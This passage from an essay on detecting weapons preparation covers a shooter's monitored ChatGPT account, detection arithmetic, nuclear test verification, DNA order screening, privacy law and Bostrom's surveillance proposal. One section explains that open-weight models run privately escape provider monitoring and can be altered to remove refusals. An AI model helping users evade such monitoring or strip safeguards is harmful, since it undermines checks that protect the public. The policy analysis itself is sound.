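In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The attacker had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had noticed the account eight months earlier. The case is a rare public example of how a provider's monitoring works from start to finish, although it was a shooting with no unusual weapon.

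In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it, because they had not found "credible and imminent planning" (1News (2026) gives the company's account of its threshold at the time). According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by The Standard, about a dozen employees had debated what to do, and some saw the conversations as a sign of real danger. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the attack.

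Norway's security service had Breivik's name but did not follow it up. In this case, the company never passed the warning on, so the police could not compare it with anything they already knew.

OpenAI later found that the attacker had a second account. According to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, it also changed its procedures and told the Canadian government that it would now refer the original account to the police. A ban alone has the same weakness as a refused sale that the seller doesn't report.

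It is uncertain whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police would have received it eight months earlier, with no imminent plan to investigate, and might have closed the file. Requiring danger to be imminent also suits weapons preparation badly, because preparation can take months and the best time to intervene is usually before anything is imminent. But a lower threshold would send the police many more conversations from people who were writing fiction, venting anger or asking out of curiosity.

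The argument has since moved to the courts and the press. In September, Mother Jones published what it said were the attacker's conversations, though The Canadian Press notes in *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) that the magazine did not disclose its sources. Owen (2026) reports in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* that British Columbia's departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, called a further report in November "deeply disturbing" and repeated her calls for stronger regulation.

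Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California. The Canadian Press reported on 5 December that the judge had ordered the shooter's ChatGPT conversations made public (*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had wanted to keep them confidential, and the order removes most of the redactions, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). There are strong reasons for disclosure in this case, but it also shows that words typed in private may end up in front of reviewers, police, lawyers and newspaper readers.

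### Models that run on private machines

A provider can scan only the conversations that pass through its servers. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the questions and answers stay there, so no company classifier or employee reviews them, and there is no account to ban. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but the user can alter their copy.

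Using an open-weight model can still leave a log. The models in the bede.im comparison ran through the online service OpenRouter, which sent the questions to other companies' computers. Whether anyone could detect misuse depends on what those companies record and check. The most capable open models are also large. The biggest are about a terabyte, too large for an ordinary computer's memory, so running one privately takes expensive equipment. Smaller models run on a good home computer, and they are improving.

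A private user may not give up much quality. In the same comparison, a molecular biologist gave the two best open-weight answers 85 per cent and the older Claude model's answer 75 per cent. One judge's scores on one question are weak evidence about models in general, but they show that a user does not always need a monitored service to get a good answer.

The remaining traces are weak evidence of weapons preparation. A website may record the download, but a popular model has many lawful users. The computer draws no more power than one running a game. A monitor would need access to the machine to see the conversation itself, and because nothing distinguishes the relevant machines from others, it would need access to everyone's.

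The last good opportunity to act without watching users is before the developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. While the model is still on the company's servers, evaluators can test it for dangerous abilities.

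## Estimating what would be caught and who would be wrongly flagged

Once a model is public, finding the people who misuse it would require searching many private computers. Whether such a search is worthwhile depends on three numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of real weapons projects that a detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of lawful cases that it flags by mistake. The *base rate* is the share of all watched cases that are real weapons projects. When real projects are very rare, even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people.

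### Searching a population

If one person in a million is undeterrable, to use Bostrom's figure, and all such people are preparing weapons, a country of 300 million would have 300 plotters. Suppose a detector examines everybody, catching 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Any real method of judging people's intentions would probably be much less accurate.

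300 × 0.99 = 297 plotters flagged

299,999,700 × 0.001 ≈ 300,000 innocent people flagged

Only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a plotter, and three plotters would not be flagged. If it took one investigator a week to clear each person, the work would occupy more than 6,000 investigators for a year. Some innocent people would suffer badly, like the man Japanese police wrongly suspected after the Matsumoto attack.

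An alarm still raises the chance that a flagged person is a plotter from one in a million to about one in a thousand. That might justify a quick second check, but not an arrest. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the flagged people to be plotters.

The assumed base rate is also probably too high, because most people who would not be deterred by punishment are not building anything. If there were 30 plotters instead of 300, the detector would flag about 10,000 innocent people for each real plotter.

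A search is much more practical when it starts with a narrower group that has a high base rate of attackers. The Norwegian customs list that included Breivik had 41 names, so at least one person in 41 was preparing an attack. Investigators still need a signature that identifies the attacker, however, and nothing in the records of PST, Norway's domestic security service, distinguished Breivik from the other 40.

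### Searching sites

Screening large data centres would produce far fewer false alarms than screening people, because there are so few sites. Suppose there are 1,300 sites above 10 megawatts, near the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and one is breaking a treaty. A detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate, ten times that of the detector for people, would wrongly flag about 13 sites, few enough for inspectors to visit them all.

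Smaller projects resemble many more lawful sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of mid-sized commercial customers also have electrical loads of about that size. The table uses an assumed total of 5 million such customers and compares the number of false alarms with the number of chemical facilities that OPCW inspectors visited in 2023, which was 162.

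| Where one illicit site might be | Lawful sites wrongly flagged at 1 per cent | Time to visit them at the OPCW's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 large data centres | 13 | 1 month |
| 30,000 data centres of all but the smallest sizes | 300 | Nearly 2 years |
| 5 million commercial buildings | 50,000 | About 300 years |

Even with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the search would flag 5,000 innocent owners for a single illicit building, about five times as many false alarms per real case as in the search for plotters. Watching sites would no longer have the advantage of fewer false alarms, though a visit to a business may be less upsetting than an investigation of someone's private life.

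The hit rate also falls. The satellite program behind the 10-megawatt threshold missed all four of the smaller data centres in its sample. If it could find half of such sites, it would miss four in a row only one time in sixteen. Its true hit rate for them is therefore probably below half, but four cases are too few to estimate how far below.

All these figures also depend on the illicit site being on the list. The counts include only buildings that researchers know to be data centres, and probably leave out many private and Chinese ones. Inspectors could therefore check every flagged site and still miss the illicit one.

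### Combining signals

A monitor with two detectors can raise an alarm when either one responds, or only when both do. Suppose that satellite images and electricity records each have a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and that their errors are unrelated. Among 30,000 sites, the choice matters a great deal:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of flagging the illicit site | Lawful sites flagged |
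|---|---|---|
| Satellite images alone | 70% | 300 |
| Either method | 91% | About 600 |
| Both methods | 49% | 3 |

An inspectorate with plenty of staff might act on an alarm from either method. One that has to justify every visit might require alarms from both, and would then miss the site about half the time.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining methods raises the chance of detection if the methods are independent, but they often are not. A cryptocurrency mine has both a steady electricity load and conspicuous cooling, so a mine that triggers one detector is likely to trigger the other. If the second method also flags half the lawful sites that the first flags, requiring both leaves 150 false alarms instead of the 3 expected if the methods were independent.

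Two detection methods can also miss the same site for the same reason. A builder who puts a site underground hides it from both satellites and aircraft, so adding aircraft to a satellite search helps little. A record of missing chips would add more, because it doesn't depend on what the building looks like.

### Looking again

Longer preparation gives a monitor more chances to find a project. If each monthly check has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it, the chance of finding it within *n* months is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 47 per cent after six months, 72 per cent after a year and 92 per cent after two years.

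This calculation also assumes that each look is independent of the others. Suppose instead that half of all sites appear completely ordinary, so the method never finds them, while each look has a 20 per cent chance of finding any of the others. The average chance of having found a site is still 10 per cent after the first look, but it reaches only 47 per cent after a year and can never pass 50 per cent.

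False alarms also accumulate. Thirteen new false alarms a month among the large data centres add up to 156 in a year. If the detector instead flags the same 13 lawful sites every month, inspectors may need to clear them only once.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing makes it less likely that a rival government is hiding something, but cannot rule it out. Suppose a government believes there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden site and carries out a search that would find one 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve a hidden site, and the search would miss 10 of them. The search would also find nothing in the other 900. After an empty search, the chance of a hidden site is therefore 10 in 910, or about 1 per cent.

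A more suspicious government that started at 50 per cent would still estimate 9 per cent after the same search. If the search had only a 10 per cent chance of success, the first government's estimate would fall only from 10 per cent to 9. An empty result is reassuring only if the search would probably have found something if there was something to find, and two governments can reasonably draw different conclusions from it.

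### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem when they tried to ban nuclear tests. In September 1957 the United States carried out a 1.7-kiloton test, the first underground nuclear explosion that kept all its radioactive products below ground. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that an instrument in Alaska detected the explosion from 3,700 kilometres away. But that day's recording contained many other signals of about the same size. About ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves comparable to those from this test, so one such test a year would be hidden among about 3,650 earthquakes.

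Experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to tell explosions from earthquakes, and accepted only one method. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards, while an earthquake should produce a downward first movement at some stations. The method requires clear signals at several stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations worldwide. The British proposed 160 to 170 posts on land, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more.

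The remaining 10 per cent would need a visit. Soviet experts expected about 20 such events a year and American experts about 100, a figure that also appears in the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*. In January 1959 the American side reported that new test data suggested there were perhaps ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes of any given explosive equivalent as the experts had thought.

By 1963 the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted at least seven. Suppose one unidentified event in a year is a secret test and inspectors choose at random:

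| Unidentified events in a year | Chance that three inspections include the test | Chance that seven do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 35% |
| 100 | 3% | 7% |

The percentages are only illustrative, because the 1958 estimates were for the whole network while the quotas applied only to Soviet territory. Still, three inspections among 20 unidentified events would have been a better check than seven among 100, so reducing the number of unidentified events could have helped more than winning the argument over the quota. Inspectors would also have chosen better than at random, and a country that tested repeatedly would have run a larger risk of being caught. If ten of 100 unidentified events were tests, three random inspections would have had a 27 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven a 53 per cent chance.

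Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the figures of three and seven inspections were both political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than technical results. Every inspection offered one side reassurance and a chance to spy on the other. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many were necessary, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

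Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, tried to break the impasse by using the base rate. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas apparently of little military interest. He suggested that the United States could accept three inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union plus two in the Kuriles alone, which accounted for 38 per cent of Soviet earthquakes and had no important military installations. Wiesner thought this would deter secret testing about as well as five inspections anywhere. He also suggested pooling the quotas over five years, so that inspectors could make up to seven visits in a suspicious year and fewer in a quiet one.

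The governments never agreed. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor a ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Nobody could have been sure of that in advance, but holding out for more certainty meant decades more of underground testing.

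### The signal of 22 June 2020

Governments agreed on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1996. It is not yet in force because nine countries that must ratify it have not done so, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test near its old test site at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

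The CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test. Eleven days later, CTBTO (2026) added that it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Their estimated positions were well over 100 kilometres from the test site and about 60 kilometres apart. The two statements are compatible, because the network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far too small for anyone to establish their cause from its data alone. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, nevertheless found it unclear why the second statement took so long.

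An American official, Christopher Yeaw, said there was "very little possibility" that the signal was anything but an explosion. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, was much less certain. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that the mix of waves was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so the event could have been natural (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). NORSAR estimated the event's size as equivalent to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. An independent analyst, Christopher Wright, told Science that a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could also have caused the signal (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, 2026).

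The United States says China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called *decoupling*. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, finds the accusation credible. The American estimate is 10 tonnes, but decoupling could have reduced the apparent size by a factor of at least 20 to 40. The real yield would then have been at least 200 to 400 tonnes, which Rombach considers too large for a permitted chemical experiment. He thinks the second jolt could have been the cavity collapsing.

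The larger yield follows only if the explosion was decoupled, which is part of what the United States has to prove. NORSAR got both the jolts and the mix of waves from the same weak recording, so the second jolt is not independent confirmation either. Rombach accepts that the evidence is inconclusive.

Other kinds of evidence would be more useful, but so far they have not settled the question. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in satellite images to support or disprove the claim. Nobody has announced finding radioactive traces. American agencies may have secret evidence, and Richards, the seismologist, told Science that Chinese colleagues surely have recordings from closer stations that could help.

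#### More sensitive detectors find more earthquakes

In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* (2026), the seismologist Ivan Kitov searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June again, comparing their signals with those from known earlier events. This method can detect events about ten times smaller than the usual method can. It found 30 events in three days in an area roughly the size of France. The official bulletin listed only one, which Kitov considered too strong to mistake for a secret test. Most of the 30 happened at times of day that suggested mining or other industry, though analysts had yet to check the automatic results.

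Ten events a day would make more than 3,600 a year in that one region. Lowering the detection threshold improves the chance of recording a small test, but it also adds many lawful blasts and earthquakes that someone has to explain. The United States is working on identification. Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, reported that the country set off an underground chemical explosion on 30 September to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests.

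Suppose, for illustration, that the 2020 signal was three times as likely if China had carried out a test as if it had not. Someone who had thought the chance of a test was 50 per cent would now put it at 75 per cent, and someone who had started at 5 per cent would put it at 14 per cent. Better seismology might narrow the gap between them, but inspectors at the site could do far more, such as by looking for an underground cavity. The treaty allows such inspections only once it is in force. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments have been discussing the matter in private.

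### How much verification is enough?

Many arms control specialists think verification need only make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. Kitov applies this standard to nuclear tests, and Wiesner judged inspection quotas by how well they would deter. If a government would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught passes 10 per cent. Weapons designers tend to want more than one test, and if each test has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the chance that at least one of ten is caught is 65 per cent.

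The standard also depends on what a country could gain by cheating. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies report that concluded that tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, and tests of 100 to 1,000 tonnes could help improve more advanced designs. China already has about 600 warheads. A missed test of this size would be a serious breach, but it would not suddenly give a country without nuclear weapons the ability to destroy cities.

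In the newsletter *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon warn AI researchers against planning verification around the worst case. The IAEA, for example, aims to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time, a more modest goal than accounting for every gram. But Panda and McKeon also accept that governments find it harder to dismiss worst cases as the possible consequences grow.

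Deterrence fails against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, so these people have to be intercepted, and missing even one may be enough for a catastrophe. In the country of 300 million, a detector with a 99 per cent hit rate would miss three of the 300 plotters on average, and would have only about a 5 per cent chance of catching them all (0.99³⁰⁰). A 95 per cent chance of catching them all would require a hit rate of about 99.98 per cent. The 99 per cent detector would prevent nearly all the harm if each plotter could kill only a few people, but it would almost certainly fail if any one of them could devastate civilisation.

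This is a strong objection to relying on deterrence for a weapon that anyone could make. It is much weaker for a state's secret reactor or data centre, where there may be only one project to find and a government with a lot to lose. The objection also does not show that watching everybody would work. A monitor usually raises the hit rate by treating weaker signs as suspicious, which flags more innocent people. If raising the hit rate to 99.98 per cent also raised the false positive rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the detector would flag 3 million innocent people and still have about a one-in-twenty chance of missing a plotter.

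## Choosing the least intrusive monitoring that still works

A detector that examines everybody can flag hundreds of thousands of innocent people and still miss a plotter, so it makes sense to start with methods that examine nobody and add more intrusive ones only where needed. In *The future of surveillance*, Garfinkel describes two outcomes to avoid, which are surveillance that invades privacy without enough accountability and a serious threat that somewhat more surveillance would have stopped.

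How intrusive a method is depends on how many people it affects and how much it reveals about each of them. This table ranks eight options roughly from least to most intrusive:

| Option | What it catches | What it misses | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a material at its source | Anyone who still has to obtain the material | Builders who already have it or can use something else | A supplier country can withhold it for political or commercial advantage |
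| Sensors at places | Reactors, large data centres and other conspicuous sites | Small or ordinary-looking sites | Operators can collect trade secrets, or readings from private homes |
| Identity-blind checks | Orders or cargo that match a list | Anything that is not on the list | Whoever controls the list can add lawful things to it |
| Duties on providers | Purchases that look odd to the seller | Builders whose purchases look ordinary | Firms can turn away whole groups of customers to avoid trouble |
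| Licensing of a small profession | Unsuitable people who seek access to dangerous work | Approved insiders, and anyone working elsewhere | Officials can exclude critics or foreigners |
| Protected whistleblowers | Projects with a team | Builders who work alone | Colleagues can settle grudges with false reports |
| Targeted warrants | People against whom there is already some evidence | People nobody suspects | Police can exaggerate the evidence to a judge who hears only their side |
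| General surveillance | In principle, any visible act of preparation | Thoughts, and acts that look innocent | A government can use it against its opponents |

For each route the builder could take, an assessor can work down the table and stop when the chance of catching the project in time is good enough. Someone who wants to make plutonium needs a reactor, so sensors that monitor places may be enough. A centrifuge plant would escape most of those sensors, so that route also needs export controls and people willing to talk. Neither route justifies watching the general population. Malware is much harder to detect because the first three options are almost useless against it.

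Control at the source works best when it removes the material altogether. Since 1978 the United States has helped research reactors replace highly enriched uranium with fuel that is unsuitable for bombs. Operators have converted or closed more than 100 facilities that used highly enriched uranium. These sites now hold much less that is worth stealing, and achieving this did not require investigating potential thieves.

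Licensing affects only people who choose a particular job, but it relies on judging them correctly. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the sender was one of the few people who already had permission to handle anthrax.

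A whistleblower scheme requires no files on anybody until someone makes a report. But the people who know most may have a lot to lose by reporting. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Countries can promise in a treaty not to punish such reports, but an employee of a secret project would have to believe that promise before relying on it to come forward.

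### Screening DNA orders without revealing them

A company that screens DNA orders has to protect both the customer's sequence, which may be commercially valuable, and the list of dangerous sequences, which could help someone who wants to misuse it. SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation, compares an order with the list without exposing either. Its developers explain how it works in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024).

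The basic tool is a *hash*, a calculation that turns a piece of data into a code that is very hard to reverse. Identical pieces always produce identical codes, so a computer can find matches by comparing only the codes. Ordinary hashing would not be safe enough here because DNA has only four letters, and an attacker could hash huge numbers of short sequences in advance and look up the results. SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret key into the calculation, and neither the DNA company nor the database holds that key.

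A check has five steps:

1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and works out the protein fragments they would encode.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends the result to several computers called key servers.
3. Each key server applies its own share of the secret key and returns the answer. The servers see only disguised pieces, so they learn nothing about the sequence.
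4. The company's software removes the random number. It now has a code for each piece, but it does not have the key.
5. The software sends the codes to the database, which holds codes for the hazard list made with the same key. The database looks for matches and answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

A server can apply its key to a piece of DNA without receiving the DNA itself. In a simplified example, the DNA is the number 5, the company's random number is 3 and the server's key is 2. The company calculates 5³ = 125 and sends the result to the server, which squares it and returns 15,625. The company takes the cube root and gets 25, which is 5², the original number with the key applied. With numbers this small, the company could easily guess the key, so the real system uses arithmetic that is infeasible to reverse.

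No single key server can reveal the secret key. In one arrangement that Baum and colleagues describe, each of five servers holds a share of the key. Any three can do the calculation together, but two shares reveal nothing about the key. The servers regularly replace their shares, so a thief would have to break into three of them before the next change. They also limit how many requests they answer, which stops anyone from testing every possible sequence.

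The privacy is not complete. Whoever runs the database learns the length of an order and, if there is a match, which entries it matched. The DNA company still knows who its customer is and what sequence it is making, but the system does not give that information to an outside screener.

The developers tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have denied about 0.4 per cent of the genes. Every one of these came from a listed hazard or a close relative, so the developers counted no false alarms. They did not count a denial as a false alarm just because the customer was lawful. Nothing suggests that any of the denied orders was for a weapon, and vaccine researchers also need dangerous sequences.

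Such researchers can attach to their order a digital certificate signed by their institution's biosafety officer. The system then lets the permitted sequences through and notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. The certificate identifies the researcher, so the check is identity-blind except for people who want something on the list. The developers estimated that the system would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide.

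Secrecy also creates a risk of abuse. The design allows scientists to add new hazards without revealing what they are, although every entry in the version tested was public. If the list were secret, an outsider could not easily tell whether somebody had added a harmless sequence to obstruct a competitor. The damage here would be limited, because a customer whose order was refused could complain. Using the same technique on private messages would be far more dangerous, because a government could add political slogans to the list.

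Screening catches only orders that pass through it and contain something its list covers. In tests by the *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* programme at NIST, the American standards agency, DNA companies using various systems had a median hit rate of 96.75 per cent as of July 2026. At that rate, a company would miss six or seven dangerous sequences in 200. NIST also placed twelve real orders containing fragments of viruses, and nine led to further questions. The other three did not, in some cases perhaps because the company recognised NIST as a legitimate customer.

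*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA companies have screening that an outsider can identify. Baum and colleagues estimate that members of the industry's screening consortium handle 80 per cent of global production. The two findings are compatible because a few large firms make most of the DNA. Covering the rest would require laws as well as software. The developers expect AI-designed proteins to weaken screening gradually, since sequences unlike any known hazard are hard to list in advance.

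Cost is a minor obstacle by comparison. The developers calculated that $50,000 of central hardware could handle all the world's orders for about five years, and that a $50 computer could run the software for a benchtop machine.

### Where American courts draw the line

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches. If a monitoring method counts as a search, police usually need a warrant, which a judge issues only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Courts have considered several of the signatures that could reveal weapons preparation, mostly in drug and robbery cases.

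In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that federal agents had conducted a search when they used a thermal imager on a home from a car in the street. The agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under powerful lamps at his home in Oregon, and the imager showed that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm. Although it showed only warm patches, the Court considered this a search because the agents had used a device that the public did not generally use, and had learned something about the inside of a home that would otherwise have required going in.

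Industrial sites have much less legal protection than homes. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed environmental officials to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. A thermal image of a suspected reactor is therefore much easier to defend in court than the same image of a row of houses.

*Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) concerned a nearly identity-blind check. While one officer wrote Roy Caballes a warning for speeding, another walked a drug-detection dog around the car. The dog reacted, and the officers found marijuana. The Court ruled that the sniff required no suspicion of drugs, because it could reveal only something that nobody had a right to possess. The Court distinguished the sniff from the use of a thermal imager, which could also reveal lawful activity inside a home.

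Justice David Souter objected that dogs make mistakes, citing a study in which they gave false positives between 12.5 and 60 per cent of the time in artificial tests. A dog that reacts to a car with no contraband exposes an innocent driver's belongings to a search, so the privacy of the check depends on its accuracy. The ruling also helps little with dual-use goods. Stolen plutonium is contraband in nearly anyone's hands, but a sensor that detects fermenters or AI chips mostly reveals lawful property.

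The city of Naperville, Illinois, which runs its own electricity utility, replaced residents' meters with smart meters that recorded their use every 15 minutes. This raised the number of readings from one a month to 2,880 in a 30-day month. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that collecting the readings was a search, because they could show what people were doing at home. But it found the search reasonable without a warrant, since the city wanted the data to run its electricity network and not to prosecute anyone. The court warned that its conclusion could change if the city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. Using the same meters to look for hidden computers would be a different purpose, and might need a different justification.

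The remaining cases concern records that a company already holds. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a series of robberies obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, containing 12,898 location points. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that obtaining the records was a search, even though the phone companies had collected them for their own business.

*Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this protection to a much shorter period. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) recounts that a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000 in May 2019. Police had no suspect, so they used a *geofence warrant*, a warrant for a company's data on whose phones were at a given place and time. Google first supplied data without names for 19 accounts near the credit union and eventually identified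 three people, including Okello Chatrie.

In June the Court ruled by six votes to three that this was a search. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", while Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no such expectation of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, lower courts must now decide whether police had enough reason for the warrant and whether it was specific enough.

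That unresolved question matters for detecting preparation. A geofence warrant resembles the Norwegian customs list that included Breivik, since both start with a place or a firm and produce the names of mostly innocent people. But police investigating the robbery knew what crime had happened, where and when, while police looking for preparation often could not name any of these.

Payment records have had weaker protection than location records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in their bank's records, and *Carpenter* did not overturn that decision.

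Germany's highest court has gone further in restricting searches for people who might be preparing an attack. After 11 September 2001, German police searched for hidden terrorists by combining records from universities, residents' registries and the central register of foreigners. They looked for men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and had a Muslim background. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, they collected data on about 5.2 million people and narrowed the list to roughly 11,000. As far as the court could tell, the nationwide search did not uncover any hidden terrorists.

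A Moroccan student challenged the search, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that it had violated his rights. Police may carry out such a search only when specific facts point to a concrete danger to people's lives, the security of the state or something equally important. A general fear of terrorism is not enough. The German court treated combining the records as a serious intrusion, even though each office had collected them lawfully, whereas American courts have mostly asked whether obtaining a particular kind of record is a search.

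### Bostrom's wearable camera

General surveillance would go far beyond anything these courts have approved. Bostrom's example is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby.

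If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to an official at a monitoring station. The official can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. Arrests or other penalties come only when the wearer refuses to stop after repeated warnings. People may remove the tag only in places that other sensors cover, which include most indoor spaces.

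To protect privacy, Bostrom's system automatically blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can also hide faces and name tags unless they are needed for an investigation. Software and human supervisors monitor the officials to prevent abuse.

He argues that such a system could soon be affordable. If monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring all eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1 per cent of global economic output. The $140 figure is hypothetical, but he thinks that at this price the system would probably save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

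Waiting until the danger is obvious might not work, because a surveillance system would take many years to build, while a discovery that let anyone cause mass destruction could spread within hours or days. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He acknowledges that this creates a danger of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government only has to switch the system on.

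He suggests *structured transparency* as one safeguard. Several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. SecureDNA's key servers apply a similar principle on a small scale. The principle is much easier to apply to DNA orders, which a computer can compare with a list, than to a video of someone's kitchen, from which software has to infer the person's intent.

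Bostrom also lists serious harms from surveillance. It could protect dictators from rebellion, let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He argues that the danger of easily made weapons is another reason for surveillance, and a stronger one the more likely such weapons are. He does not judge whether it outweighs the harms.

### The case against watching everyone

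The paper gave those harms little space because, Bostrom explained, they were already well known. Hanson objected in Overcoming Bias that anyone who searches for new advantages of stronger government should search just as seriously for new disadvantages. He also worried that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the response to early fears about nanotechnology.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has written the fullest alternative. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that even the harshest empires had limits, because rulers could not watch everyone and needed many people to enforce their orders. Surveillance can now collect the information and AI can interpret it. He fears that a small elite, or even a board of five people, could control a whole country and leave opponents nowhere to regroup, so that a bad government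 might last indefinitely.

This objection is stronger than a general dislike of being watched, because Bostrom wants to prevent an irreversible catastrophe and a permanent dictatorship might be one too. Supervisors who watch the officials would help little if the problem were the government that appoints the supervisors.

In a later essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) quotes the freedom tag scenario and replies that central authorities are often a source of risk. He points to government-funded research that may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and to the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the virus spread through the air. The origin of the pandemic remains disputed, but the argument does not depend on it. The Soviet government ran its own biological weapons programme, and no Soviet system for watching citizens would have stopped it.

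His alternative, *d/acc*, stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, without giving more power to a central authority. These include air filters, cheap virus detectors, wastewater monitoring and vaccines that many places can make against disease, and more secure software and hardware against hacking.

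Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that ends within two months. Filters remove much of the virus from indoor air, and about 60 per cent of people wear masks when a detector warns them and stay home when they test positive. These measures don't have to be perfect, and they don't depend on knowing who released the virus or whether anyone did. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and clean air halves that to 1.5. If precautions then prevent just over a third of the remaining infections, the outbreak shrinks.

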